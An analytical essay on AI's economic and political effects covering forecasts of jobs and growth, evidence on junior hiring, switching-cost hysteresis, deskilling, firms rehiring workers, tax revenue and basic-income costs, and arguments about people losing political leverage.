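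Karger and colleagues also collect other published forecasts. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries most exposed to AI. In 2025 Amodei suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, far above the economists' 6%.

| Forecast | What it assumes about AI | Output | Work |
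|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (Karger and colleagues) | Their own expectations | Growth of 2.5% a year | 58.3% of adults in the labour force in 2050 |
| Economists, rapid scenario | Outperforms people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.3% a year, later 3.5% | 55% of adults in the labour force in 2050 |
| AI experts, rapid scenario | The same | 3.7% a year, later 5.3% | 18% of the labour force in office jobs in 2050 |
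| Acemoglu | Limited adoption | 0.07 points a year of extra productivity growth | About 5% of tasks automated in ten years |
| OECD | Ten years of use in highly exposed countries | 0.4–1.3 points a year of extra productivity growth | None given |
| Amodei | Rapid progress within five years | None given | Unemployment of 10–20% |
| Epoch AI | Does all remote work, in huge quantities | Doubles to more than tenfold | Half of displaced workers change jobs (assumed) |
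| Korinek and Suh | Machines master every task in 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Wages collapse before full automation |

More evidence about AI's abilities may not settle these disagreements. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-term forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

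### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest sign of an effect is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

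Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young workers comes mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, not from layoffs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

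This fits the idea that AI takes over what beginners learned from textbooks before it takes over what experienced workers learned on the job. But it only partly fits Autor and Thompson's prediction of lower pay and possibly more jobs for junior engineers. In the ADP data, young people's employment in exposed occupations fell while their base pay hardly changed. Employers may be leaving posts empty because they are reluctant to cut starting salaries, in which case pay could still fall later.

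AI may not be the main cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have confused its effects with those of remote work. Beginners are harder to supervise and train when they work from home, so firms with remote staff have a reason to prefer experienced people. The occupations that moved online are also largely the ones that AI can help with. The correlation between occupations' rankings on these two measures is 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings are identical.

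Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI and remote work separately, each seemed to explain a drop of about five percentage points by 2025 in the junior share of hires in occupations with high exposure, relative to those with low exposure. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero. The timing also counts against AI as the cause. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

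Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach the opposite result on remote work. Adjusting for it barely changes the size of the gap in their data, even with Lambert and Schindler's measure, and the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home. They accept that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging around the pandemic, but find that young workers in exposed jobs had roughly regained their earlier relative position by November 2022 and then fell below it. However, the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

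One of the two studies counts young people in work up to June 2026, while the other measures the junior share of new hires up to 2025. The gap kept widening in 2026, years after most offices had changed their habits, so AI probably explains at least some of it, but nobody has yet shown how much.

The two causes may also be connected. Gregor Schubert found that firms that invested heavily in remote work during the pandemic later adopted AI faster, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You*. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for remote positions fell by about 19% at companies with many jobs that AI could do, such as coding or routine writing, but hardly changed at other companies. If remote work helps firms adopt AI, a study that adjusts for remote work could underestimate AI's effect.

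The data don't yet show a general collapse in demand for office workers. They are consistent with economists' ordinary forecasts, but they don't rule out the more dramatic ones, which mostly depend on AI that doesn't exist yet.

### Why effects lag behind capability

Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, expects AI's full effects to take decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he divides the process into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations rebuild their work around them. He thinks the last stage is the slowest and has hardly begun, even in software.

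Narayanan's main comparison is with electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which gained them little. Electricity's main advantage was that it could deliver power anywhere in the building, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. Factories took 40 years to adopt new layouts and new ways of training and hiring people. He thinks companies that treat an AI agent as a drop-in replacement for an employee are repeating the factory owners' mistake.

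Software developers, like the renovation firm, are limited by the work that AI hasn't sped up. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work. They also have to find out what customers need, and then test, install and take responsibility for the result. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and changes nothing else, a project still takes 70% as long as before (two-thirds plus a thirtieth). Narayanan argues that the other two-thirds may even grow, since there is more code to plan and check.

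Unreliability is another obstacle, because a firm that can't predict which tasks an agent will fail has to check all of its work. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, by the team's measures, improved by only five or ten percentage points.

He also argues that cheaper work can create more demand for workers. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. The number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that AI would soon replace them, and the number of translators has stayed roughly stable although AI nearly matched them years ago. These examples are good evidence against a rapid loss of jobs, but weaker evidence about living standards, because people can keep their jobs while their pay falls.

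AI agents could spread faster than electric motors did because they need little new equipment. A factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas a firm can give an AI agent access to the computers it already has. People have started using AI quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which nearly half of US workers used it, two or three years after ChatGPT appeared. Schubert's findings also suggest that firms can adopt AI faster when they have already moved their work online.

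But equipment caused only part of the delay with electricity. Firms that adopt AI agents still have to decide who checks the agents' work, who is liable for their mistakes and how beginners will gain experience if agents do the entry-level work. A law firm can buy access to an AI in an afternoon but may take years to settle those questions, so the share of workers who use AI is a poor guide to how much firms have changed.

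New firms could shorten the delay because they have no old ways of working to replace. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller, more senior staffs. If such firms can offer bookkeeping at a fraction of the usual price, established firms might lose their clients before they finish reorganising. Narayanan himself allows for a break with the historical pattern if AI begins to improve itself, though he doubts that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

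## Could employers and workers go back?

Employers can go back to human workers, and a few have already done so after AI disappointed them. But if AI overtakes the typical worker and stays cheap, most firms won't want to go back, and the change would last only because they prefer AI. Irreversibility in the economic sense is a stronger claim. It requires hysteresis, which means that firms would keep using AI even after their reason for adopting it had gone.

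### The cost of switching

Suppose a worker costs a firm $100,000 a year, and an AI can do her whole job equally well. Switching costs $50,000 in either direction. To adopt AI, the firm has to pay her redundancy money and set up the software, and to return, it has to recruit and train someone. At an interest rate of 10%, spending $50,000 once is equivalent to spending $5,000 a year indefinitely. If the firm expects prices to stay where they are, it therefore follows two rules:

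adopt AI if its yearly cost < $100,000 − $5,000 = $95,000

return to people if its yearly cost > $100,000 + $5,000 = $105,000

Between those prices, the firm keeps whatever it already has. If the AI's cost falls from $100,000 to $90,000, the firm replaces the worker. If the cost then rises back to $100,000, the firm keeps the AI, even though it originally kept the worker at that price.

Uncertainty usually widens the gap. Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) modelled firms that pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it, while the price they can charge moves at random. A firm that switches gives up the chance to wait and see whether the price moves back, so it holds off until the gain is large enough to make up for that. Dixit found significant hysteresis even when switching costs were small. His *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) used the same idea to explain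 why real firms delay investments that already look profitable and operate at a loss for long periods.

Dixit's model gives the following prices for the example, rounded to the nearest $500. The calculation assumes that the AI's cost moves randomly, with no upward or downward trend.

| Typical yearly change in the AI's cost | Firm adopts AI below | Firm returns to people above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $95,000 | $105,000 |
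| 10% | $80,500 | $124,500 |
| 20% | $72,500 | $140,500 |

With yearly changes of 20%, the gap is almost seven times as wide as with none. But in every row the firm goes back at some price, so switching costs delay a return without ruling it out. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a theoretical paper, shows that greater volatility doesn't always widen the gap. It also shows that longer-lasting shocks narrow the gap for firms that are close to switching, since a firm that expects a price rise to last has less reason to wait.

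The price of AI may matter far more than the gap. If AI were as cheap for the worker's whole job as in the earlier bookkeeping example, at $1 for every $60 of human work, it would cost about $1,700 a year. That cost would have to rise 60-fold before the firm preferred a person if switching were free, and 63-fold with the switching cost and stable prices. The low price would therefore be nearly the whole reason the firm kept using AI, and a tax, a ban or a severe chip shortage could still lead it to hire a person again.

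### Competitors and rebuilt offices

Mostaque expects AI to last mainly because of competition. He told Bilyeu, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that economies run almost entirely by AI would outcompete those that still relied on people. A firm that went back to human bookkeepers would likewise lose clients to cheaper rivals.

This is a good reason to doubt that one firm would go back alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that a whole industry could, because higher AI prices or a new law would affect the firm's domestic rivals too. Foreign rivals are harder to deal with, especially in work that clients can buy online.

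Going back also becomes more expensive as firms reorganise around AI. Once factory owners had arranged their machines along an assembly line, they couldn't return to a central steam engine without moving them again. An office might close its training department, give up its desks and replace its filing system with one that only software can use. If these changes raised the cost of going back from $50,000 to $500,000 per job, the firm in the example would return to people only when AI cost more than $150,000 a year, even with stable prices.

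It would therefore be cheaper for a government that wanted to keep people in work to act early. Suppose the AI costs $60,000 a year. A tax of just over $35,000 would stop the firm from adopting it. Once the firm had adopted it, bringing people back would take a tax of just over $45,000, or just over $90,000 after the office had reorganised. This is probably the best economic argument for a deadline like Mostaque's, but it doesn't give a single date. The cost rises at a different time in each firm, and if reorganisation takes decades, as Narayanan expects, much of the rise would come long after 2028.

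Some of the difficulty of going back may never arise. New firms could organise themselves around people from the start, without having to undo anything. AI agents also need written instructions and access to records, so a firm that uses them may end up with its work better documented than when employees kept the knowledge in their heads. New employees could learn from those documents.

### Skills that fade

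People who let AI do their work may become worse at doing it themselves. The best-known field evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, but in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

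If AI caused the fall, skills can fade within months, even in people who still do some of the work unaided. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign the examinations at random. The patients examined without AI may have differed from earlier ones, and the doctors were busier in the second period. The researchers also didn't test whether the doctors recovered their skill after a period without AI, which matters most for whether a return is possible.

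There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic ran a randomised trial, published in January 2026, in which 52 software developers had to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. The trial was small and covered a single short session, but it suggests that the way people use AI affects how much they learn.

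Narayanan has noticed the same risk in his own research. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he describes a "dependence spiral", in which people give AI the tasks they haven't yet mastered and then lose what little skill they had. He tries to master a task before using AI for it, and spends about ten hours a week learning new methods and topics.

Firms could pay for practice in a similar way. If the $100,000 worker did her job without AI one day in 20, that would use up $5,000 of her yearly pay. Firms with dangerous or critical work might consider this cheap insurance. Most others probably wouldn't bother, because the practice would help only if they lost access to AI, and competitors that skipped it would have lower costs in the meantime.

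### Fewer beginners, then fewer experts

Experienced workers who lose a skill can relearn it, but people who never got a first job would have to learn it from scratch. If the recent fall in hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI continues, it will not visibly affect the supply of experts until years later.

Consider a profession of 4,000 people with 40-year careers, in which 100 people retire and 100 join each year. If employers hire no beginners for ten years, the profession shrinks to 3,000. If they then hire 200 a year, it returns to 4,000 in another ten years, but nobody in it then has between 10 and 20 years' experience. Employers can fill the posts faster by spending more, but that doesn't give the new workers the missing years of experience.

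Individual firms have little incentive to prevent this, because a firm that trains a beginner bears the cost and a competitor can hire her once she is useful. AI makes the problem worse if it does the simple work that used to pay for part of her training. Governments can spread the cost among firms, as Britain has done since 2017 with a levy on large employers that pays for apprenticeships.

The shortage may also matter less than the example suggests. AI might speed up training by giving beginners realistic cases and immediate feedback, and if AI becomes better than the experts, firms will need fewer of them. The shortage would be serious mainly if AI did most of the work but still needed experienced people to catch its mistakes, or if people suddenly had to take the work back.

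### Long unemployment

Economists have worried about a similar trap for workers since at least 1986, when Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers used hysteresis to explain why European unemployment had stayed high after rising in the 1970s and early 1980s. One possible reason was that people who had been out of work for years lost their skills or stopped looking. Blanchard and Summers put more weight on wage bargaining. Workers who kept their jobs negotiated only for themselves, so wages stayed too high for firms to rehire those who had lost theirs.

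The bargaining explanation doesn't fit American office work very well, because unions represent few of the workers. The other explanation could still apply. Kory Kroft, Fabian Lange and Matthew Notowidigdo sent about 12,000 fictitious applications to US employers, and found in 2013 that employers were less likely to respond to people who had been unemployed for longer. Most of the drop in responses came in the first eight months of unemployment. But the penalty was smaller in cities where jobs were scarce, probably because employers there were less inclined to blame the applicant. If AI put many bookkeepers out of work at once, employers might not hold their unemployment against them.

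Long-term unemployment doesn't have to be permanent either. In 2010, more than 40% of unemployed Americans had been out of work for over six months. By the end of 2019, the unemployment rate had fallen from a peak of 10% to about 3.5%. Some people had left the labour force and never returned, but enough others found work to show that a strong economy can undo much of the damage. This recovery took a decade and depended on employers wanting human workers again.

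### Firms that have already gone back

Mostaque expects firms that lay people off in a recession to "never rehire". Some firms have already changed their minds about replacing people with AI, though headlines have made the best-known cases seem clearer than they are.

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs and use a new AI "voice bot", but reversed the decision the following month. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it had apologised to the staff. The Market Online reported that the bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but that calls increased and managers had to offer overtime and put team leaders on the phones.

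The underlying cause seems to have been weak AI, or at least a bad forecast of what the AI could do. But the staff's union had also taken the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The bank let the affected workers keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave with redundancy pay. Since it could keep people who already knew the work, the case provides little evidence about the cost of rebuilding a team after its members have left.

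Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most famous example of a reversal, though its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, disputes that it was one. Klarna introduced a customer service chatbot in early 2024 and began recruiting human agents again in 2025. According to OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski said Klarna was hiring people for more demanding conversations it had previously outsourced, while giving AI more of the other work. By late 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, according to CX Dive (2025).

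Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski also expects Klarna's staff to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year. At that rate, Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it hired nobody (3,000 times 0.8² is 1,920), so it could still hire many people and meet that forecast. Klarna seems to have brought people back for some work but not returned to its old way of working.

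Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, reports that Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from its suppliers. They look for design faults, teach younger engineers and reprogram AI tools that weren't working well. One of Ford's vice presidents said the company had wrongly assumed that AI and a list of design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product (Quartz, 2026). Many of its most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge.

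IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire Staff Quickly* points out that Ford hasn't said it dismissed those engineers because of AI. Ford also still uses AI, and Rogelberg reports that 33 of its plants use an AI system with more than 1,000 cameras to check parts during assembly. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, but it used both AI and the veterans, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Its solution also depended on experienced engineers being available to hire. A firm with the same problem in 2045 might find far fewer of them if employers stop training beginners now.

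Surveys suggest that rehiring is common but don't reliably show how common. In a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% of 2,000 US hiring managers said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for the same role, IBTimes UK reports. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked to return* cites a survey by the workforce-planning company Orgvue, in which 32% of organisations that had dismissed workers because of AI later had to rehire. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first is a share of all the managers surveyed and the second is a share of only the organisations that made cuts. Both could be right about the same organisations only if nearly all of them had cut jobs because of AI.

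People Matters also reports that nearly a fifth of US workers surveyed for SHL, which sells recruitment tools, said they had lost a job to AI and that their employer had then asked them to return. A fifth of all American workers would be about 30 million people, which isn't plausible when payroll data show no general loss of jobs. SHL's findings about the terms of return may be more useful. Only 6.6% of US workers would refuse to go back under any circumstances, but nearly half would want a significant pay rise and 43% would want a written guarantee of job security. These demands would make it more expensive for a firm to bring workers back, but not impossible.

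Some "AI layoffs" may have had little to do with AI. Narayanan says that in every case his team examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, says that wider economic conditions influenced most of the recent cuts. It predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. If a firm cut jobs because sales were falling and hired again when sales recovered, it didn't reverse any automation.

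Where AI really was the reason, its weaknesses explain most of the reversals. Among the managers in the Robert Half survey whose organisations had rehired, 40% said AI couldn't replace people's knowledge of the organisation, 38% said it needed more human oversight than expected, and 35% said it had raised productivity less than they hoped. Better AI could fix all three. These cases therefore show that firms can rebuild small teams within a year or two when they want people back, but not that they would want to once AI was better than the typical worker at the whole job.

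Customers' preference for dealing with people is a more durable reason to rehire. If Klarna's customers want to talk to a person about a serious debt, a better chatbot may not change their minds. Nobody has measured how many jobs would remain for this reason.

### Contracts and rules that reserve work for people

Workers and governments can also decide in advance that people will keep certain work. Dockworkers at US ports from Maine to Texas have a contract that prohibits fully automated port equipment through September 2030. Because it covers the whole coast, the ports can't undercut one another by automating. Cargo also has to be physically unloaded at a port, so the work can't be moved elsewhere over the internet. Shippers could use ports on the Pacific or in Canada, but they would pay for a longer journey by land.

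Even so, unions may eventually give up such protection in exchange for compensation. In 1960 dockworkers on the Pacific coast accepted new machinery in return for guarantees on pay and retirement. Containers later eliminated most of the work of loading ships by hand. Existing workers got a share of the gains, but younger people who might have become dockworkers did not.

A contract like this would be much weaker in an office. Unions represent only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States, so a unionised insurer would usually compete with insurers that had no such contract. Office work can also move abroad. Information Age reports that in the year Commonwealth Bank kept its 45 customer service workers, it was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India after dismissing hundreds of people in Australia.

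Rules that require a professional's signature survive competition better, because they apply to everyone who sells the service in a country. A foreign firm with a cheap AI can't legally audit an American public company unless it meets the same requirements as its American rivals. But these rules don't stop AI from doing the work behind the signature. If an accountant can check in half an hour what used to take her two hours to do, one accountant can sign off as much work as four used to produce. Pressure to check faster would further reduce the number of accountants needed, and a signature gives little assurance if the person signing no longer has the skill to find mistakes.

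California's 2026 ban on letting AI alone decide to fire someone protects even less work. It protects workers from unfair or mistaken decisions by software, but a human manager can still decide to replace a whole department with AI. Because the rule costs employers little, it should easily survive competition.

Professions can also set limits themselves. Narayanan argues that AI researchers should do so, partly because the public will turn against AI even more strongly if researchers let it take over their work. His clearest example is peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers. He thinks handing peer review over to AI would give AI systems control over the direction of research. But he expects some rules against using AI will have to change so that people can benefit from it.

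Scientists could probably maintain a limit on AI in peer review, because they run the journals and conferences and want to understand the results themselves. Bookkeepers don't have that control, and their clients mostly want correct accounts. A client who could get them for $1 would be unlikely to accept a professional code that required paying $60 for a reconciliation.

A country acting alone could more easily keep a law protecting work that makes up a small share of its exporters' costs. If bookkeeping is 0.5% of a carmaker's costs, a law that doubled the price of bookkeeping would raise the cost of a car by only 0.5%, and the country could keep that law for decades. But if design and analysis make up 70% of an engineering consultancy's costs, doubling their price would raise its total costs by 70%, and most of its foreign clients would leave.

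## What is expected to happen to governments and schools, and could people lose the power to reverse course?

If AI replaced many office workers, governments would lose tax revenue just as more people needed support. They could make up the difference by taxing companies, computing power or spending, as long as voters could still make them do it. The best-known arguments that voters would lose that power mostly depend on the assumption that AI also replaces people who do physical work, such as soldiers, electricians and nurses.

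### How governments would lose revenue

The US government gets most of its money from people's pay. The US Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) puts federal receipts at $4.485 trillion for the ten months to July. About 87% came from individual income tax and payroll taxes, and 6.5% from corporate income tax. Some individual income tax falls on investments, so the taxes that employers withhold, mostly from wages, better show how much revenue comes from pay. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) puts withheld taxes at 67% of receipts between October and April.

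If the $100,000 worker in the earlier example is single, the government collects roughly $25,000 a year in income and payroll taxes from her job. If an AI replaces her for $1,700 and the firm keeps the savings as profit, it owes 21% of them, or about $21,000, in corporate tax. The government then loses only about $4,000 a year, plus whatever it spends on supporting her. But if the firm spends the savings on chips, it owes no tax on that money that year, because a 2025 law lets it deduct the full cost of such equipment in the year of purchase. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices, the savings go to its customers and there is no extra profit to tax.

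If total pay fell by a fifth and taxes on pay fell in proportion, the federal government would lose about $720 billion a year. Corporate tax revenue would have to nearly triple to replace that. This estimate assumes that the last two months of the fiscal year were like the first ten, which would put total federal receipts at roughly $5.4 trillion and taxes on pay at about $3.6 trillion.

So far, tax revenue has moved the opposite way. UA.News' *US budget deficit reaches nearly $2 trillion in fiscal 2026* reports that individual income tax rose by about 7% to over $2.8 trillion, while corporate tax fell by about $70 billion to $381 billion because Congress cut it. If AI were already moving a lot of income from workers to companies, taxes on pay should be weakening.

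The U.S. government has little room for a fall in revenue, though. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) attributes the largest deficit in five years partly to tariff refunds and record interest payments.

### Could the United States afford a basic income?

Mostaque thinks the US government could not afford to pay every American a poverty-level income of $16,000 a year. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he told Bilyeu that this would cost $5 trillion, slightly more than the $4.9 trillion he said the government collects in tax. At $16,000 each, $5 trillion would cover about 312 million people. The United States has about 340 million residents, of whom about 267 million are adults. The table recalculates the cost and compares it with receipts of $5.4 trillion.

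| Who receives $16,000 a year | People | Cost | Share of federal receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every resident | 340 million | $5.4 trillion | About 100% |
| Every adult | 267 million | $4.3 trillion | 79% |
| A third of today's workers | 53 million | $0.85 trillion | 16% |
| 10 million people who lose their jobs | 10 million | $0.16 trillion | 3% |

Mostaque is therefore about right if the payment goes to everyone, including children. The last row uses the number of lost jobs that Karger and colleagues attribute to AI by 2050 in their rapid scenario. Supporting only the people who lost those jobs would cost far less than paying everyone, and a government could start with them.

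Paying every adult would also cost less than it seems, because someone who receives $16,000 and pays $16,000 more in tax adds nothing to the net cost. If half of all adults did so, the net cost would be about $2.1 trillion, but that depends on enough people still having incomes to tax.

A bigger problem with Mostaque's calculation is that he compares the cost with revenue from today's economy, although he expects AI to produce far more. In Epoch AI's model, in-person workers' share of output falls below 10% only in the cases where output grows at least 26-fold. In an economy that large, about half a percent of output would be enough to pay every American adult $16,000. Funding the payments would be harder before the economy had grown that much. In the fastest of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse after about three years, when a small tax might not yet raise enough to pay everyone.

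### Taxing companies and computing

Mostaque also expects that AI companies will never report a taxable profit. He cites Amazon, which grew by reinvesting its cash, but admits that it now makes some profit. But AI companies' spending on chips is income for chipmakers, whose profits can be taxed. Congress could also stop companies from deducting the full cost of chips up front.

Governments could also tax the computing itself. To raise $4.3 trillion from the 250 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for ten billion digital workers, a government would have to charge about $17,000 a year per chip, or about $430 per digital worker. That would be a small expense for a firm that had replaced a $100,000 employee. But no country has nearly that much computing power yet, and companies could move their data centres abroad. A tax on AI services sold to domestic customers would be harder to avoid, because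 the customers would still be in the country.

Mostaque would prefer to solve this by changing who receives new money. Banks currently create most money by making loans, and he would instead issue it to people whom an AI system has verified as human. AI companies would then have to buy it from them. But paying every adult $16,000 in new money would increase the US money supply by roughly a fifth in the first year. Unless the economy produced much more, prices would rise and the payments would buy less.

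### Schools

In surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute, the share of British undergraduates who used AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025.

Using AI can stop students from learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, some of whom could use GPT-4 while practising maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so schools may have considerable control over the effect.

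Forecasts about whether schools will survive are much more speculative. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that people and firms will stop paying for training in skills that AI seems likely to take over. Suppose a bookkeeping course costs $40,000, including lost pay, and raises a student's earnings by $8,000 a year. Over a 40-year career, she would earn an extra $320,000. If she expects AI to remove the advantage after four years, she would expect to earn only an extra $32,000, which is less than the course costs, so she shouldn't take it. If students act on that forecast and it turns out to be wrong, there could be a shortage of bookkeepers.

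*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Carvalho, describes a more extreme version as a tail risk. In this scenario, people learn less because they can't compete with AI, and they have fewer skilled people to learn from. Their abilities then decline while AI's improve, so AI overtakes them sooner than it would through its own progress alone.

Governments might also cut school budgets. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine accept that parents will still want human teachers, but doubt that states will have reason to pay them once educated workers no longer bring in tax revenue. But states have also built schools for other reasons. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary education after civil wars to teach obedience. A state that no longer needed skilled workers might therefore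 keep its schools open and change what they taught.

### Courts and public agencies

AI makes it much easier to write a complaint, an appeal or a comment on a proposed law, and courts have already had to deal with bad filings. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed hundreds of decisions from around the world involving such invented material. The database covers only errors that courts caught, so it doesn't show how much AI has increased the number of filings.

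Public agencies had a similar problem before language models could write well. When the US communications regulator asked for views on its internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. A regulator can ignore identical comments fairly easily, but a language model can word each fake comment differently.

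Even honest filings could cause long delays. Suppose a benefits tribunal can decide 1,000 appeals a month and receives 950. If AI makes appealing easier and the number of appeals rises by 20%, the tribunal falls behind by 140 cases a month and has a backlog of 3,360 after two years. Some of those cases would come from people who deserved a benefit but couldn't afford a lawyer, so turning them away would be unfair. The tribunal could use AI to sort the cases, but then AI would be writing the appeals and influencing the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues worry that laws could eventually become so complex that people couldn't deal with the legal system without AI. That is conjecture, but a growing backlog would give a tribunal good reason to start using AI to sort cases.

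### Unrest

Mostaque expects low-level violence and fears something worse. He told Bilyeu that a surplus of young people without work has always led to war, but Greece and Spain are counterexamples. In 2013 more than half of young people in the labour force in both countries were unemployed. Both had large protests and new political parties, but no war.

There is good evidence that replacing workers with machines can contribute to unrest. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that the English farm riots of the early 1830s were more common in places that had adopted threshing machines, and less common where workers could find other jobs. If AI replaced office workers, the risk of unrest would therefore depend partly on how easily they could move into other work.

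Unrest can also lead governments to help people. Carvalho argues that advanced economies built welfare states partly to prevent the socialist revolutions that industrialisation had made more likely. People without much money changed the course of their countries because those in power had reason to fear them. Some writers on AI think those in power could lose that reason.

### Why governments might stop needing people

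The political form of irreversibility is lock-in, in which a state of affairs persists because those who would change it no longer have the means. Laine gives one of the clearest arguments for it in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which he and Drago later developed into *The Intelligence Curse*. The argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes able to do the vast majority of paid mental and physical work better, faster or more cheaply than people.
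2. Owners of capital, by which Laine means factories and data centres as well as money, can get results without hiring anyone. Today they have to find talented people and persuade them to help, but they could copy a talented AI.
3. Ordinary people lose their leverage. A state that doesn't need their work has little to fear from a strike, and one with automated weapons has little to fear from a mutiny.
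4. States lose a major reason to look after people. Since the Industrial Revolution, educated and fairly free citizens have made countries richer and stronger, but AI would now do that.
5. Those who own capital when this happens keep their advantage, because societies have rarely reduced inequality much except through war, revolution, state collapse or plague.

Laine says governments might pay a generous basic income, so people would not necessarily be poor. His best case is a society like Norway, but richer, more unequal and far more static. His main worry is that society would have less reason to care about people and that they could no longer change it.

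Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", in which countries with a lot of oil or minerals often grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. A government that can live on oil revenue gains little by educating its citizens. They argue that AI could have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials. Drago said on the Limitless Podcast that he is assuming AI that can automate "most or all human labor", and that the outcome isn't guaranteed even then.

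Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to take power from the public. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, and because these systems can't work without people. If AI removes the need for people, only deliberate influence remains, and it also gets weaker. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying, and governments that rely on AI for advice can become harder for voters to understand. Each firm or official who hands over a decision to AI may have a sensible reason, yet people as a whole end up with less control.

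*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progresses without interruption while people lose power. But AI depends on chip factories, power stations and international trade, and a society in serious disorder might not be able to keep them running.

### What AI would have to replace

Several steps in these arguments need much more than AI that can do computer-based work. The table separates them.

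| Step | Is computer-based work enough? |
|---|---|
| Employers stop training people | Yes, in the occupations that AI takes over |
| Companies do research and planning without human talent | Mostly, but experiments often need physical work |
| Officials and lawyers can no longer slow down or refuse bad orders | Mostly |
| Governments stop depending on taxes from people's pay | No, though they could lose a large part |
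| Strikes stop working | No, AI would also have to replace electricians, drivers and nurses |
| Soldiers and police can no longer refuse orders | No, but AI surveillance could reduce the number needed |
| Governments gain nothing from a healthy, educated population | No, unless AI replaces nearly all work |

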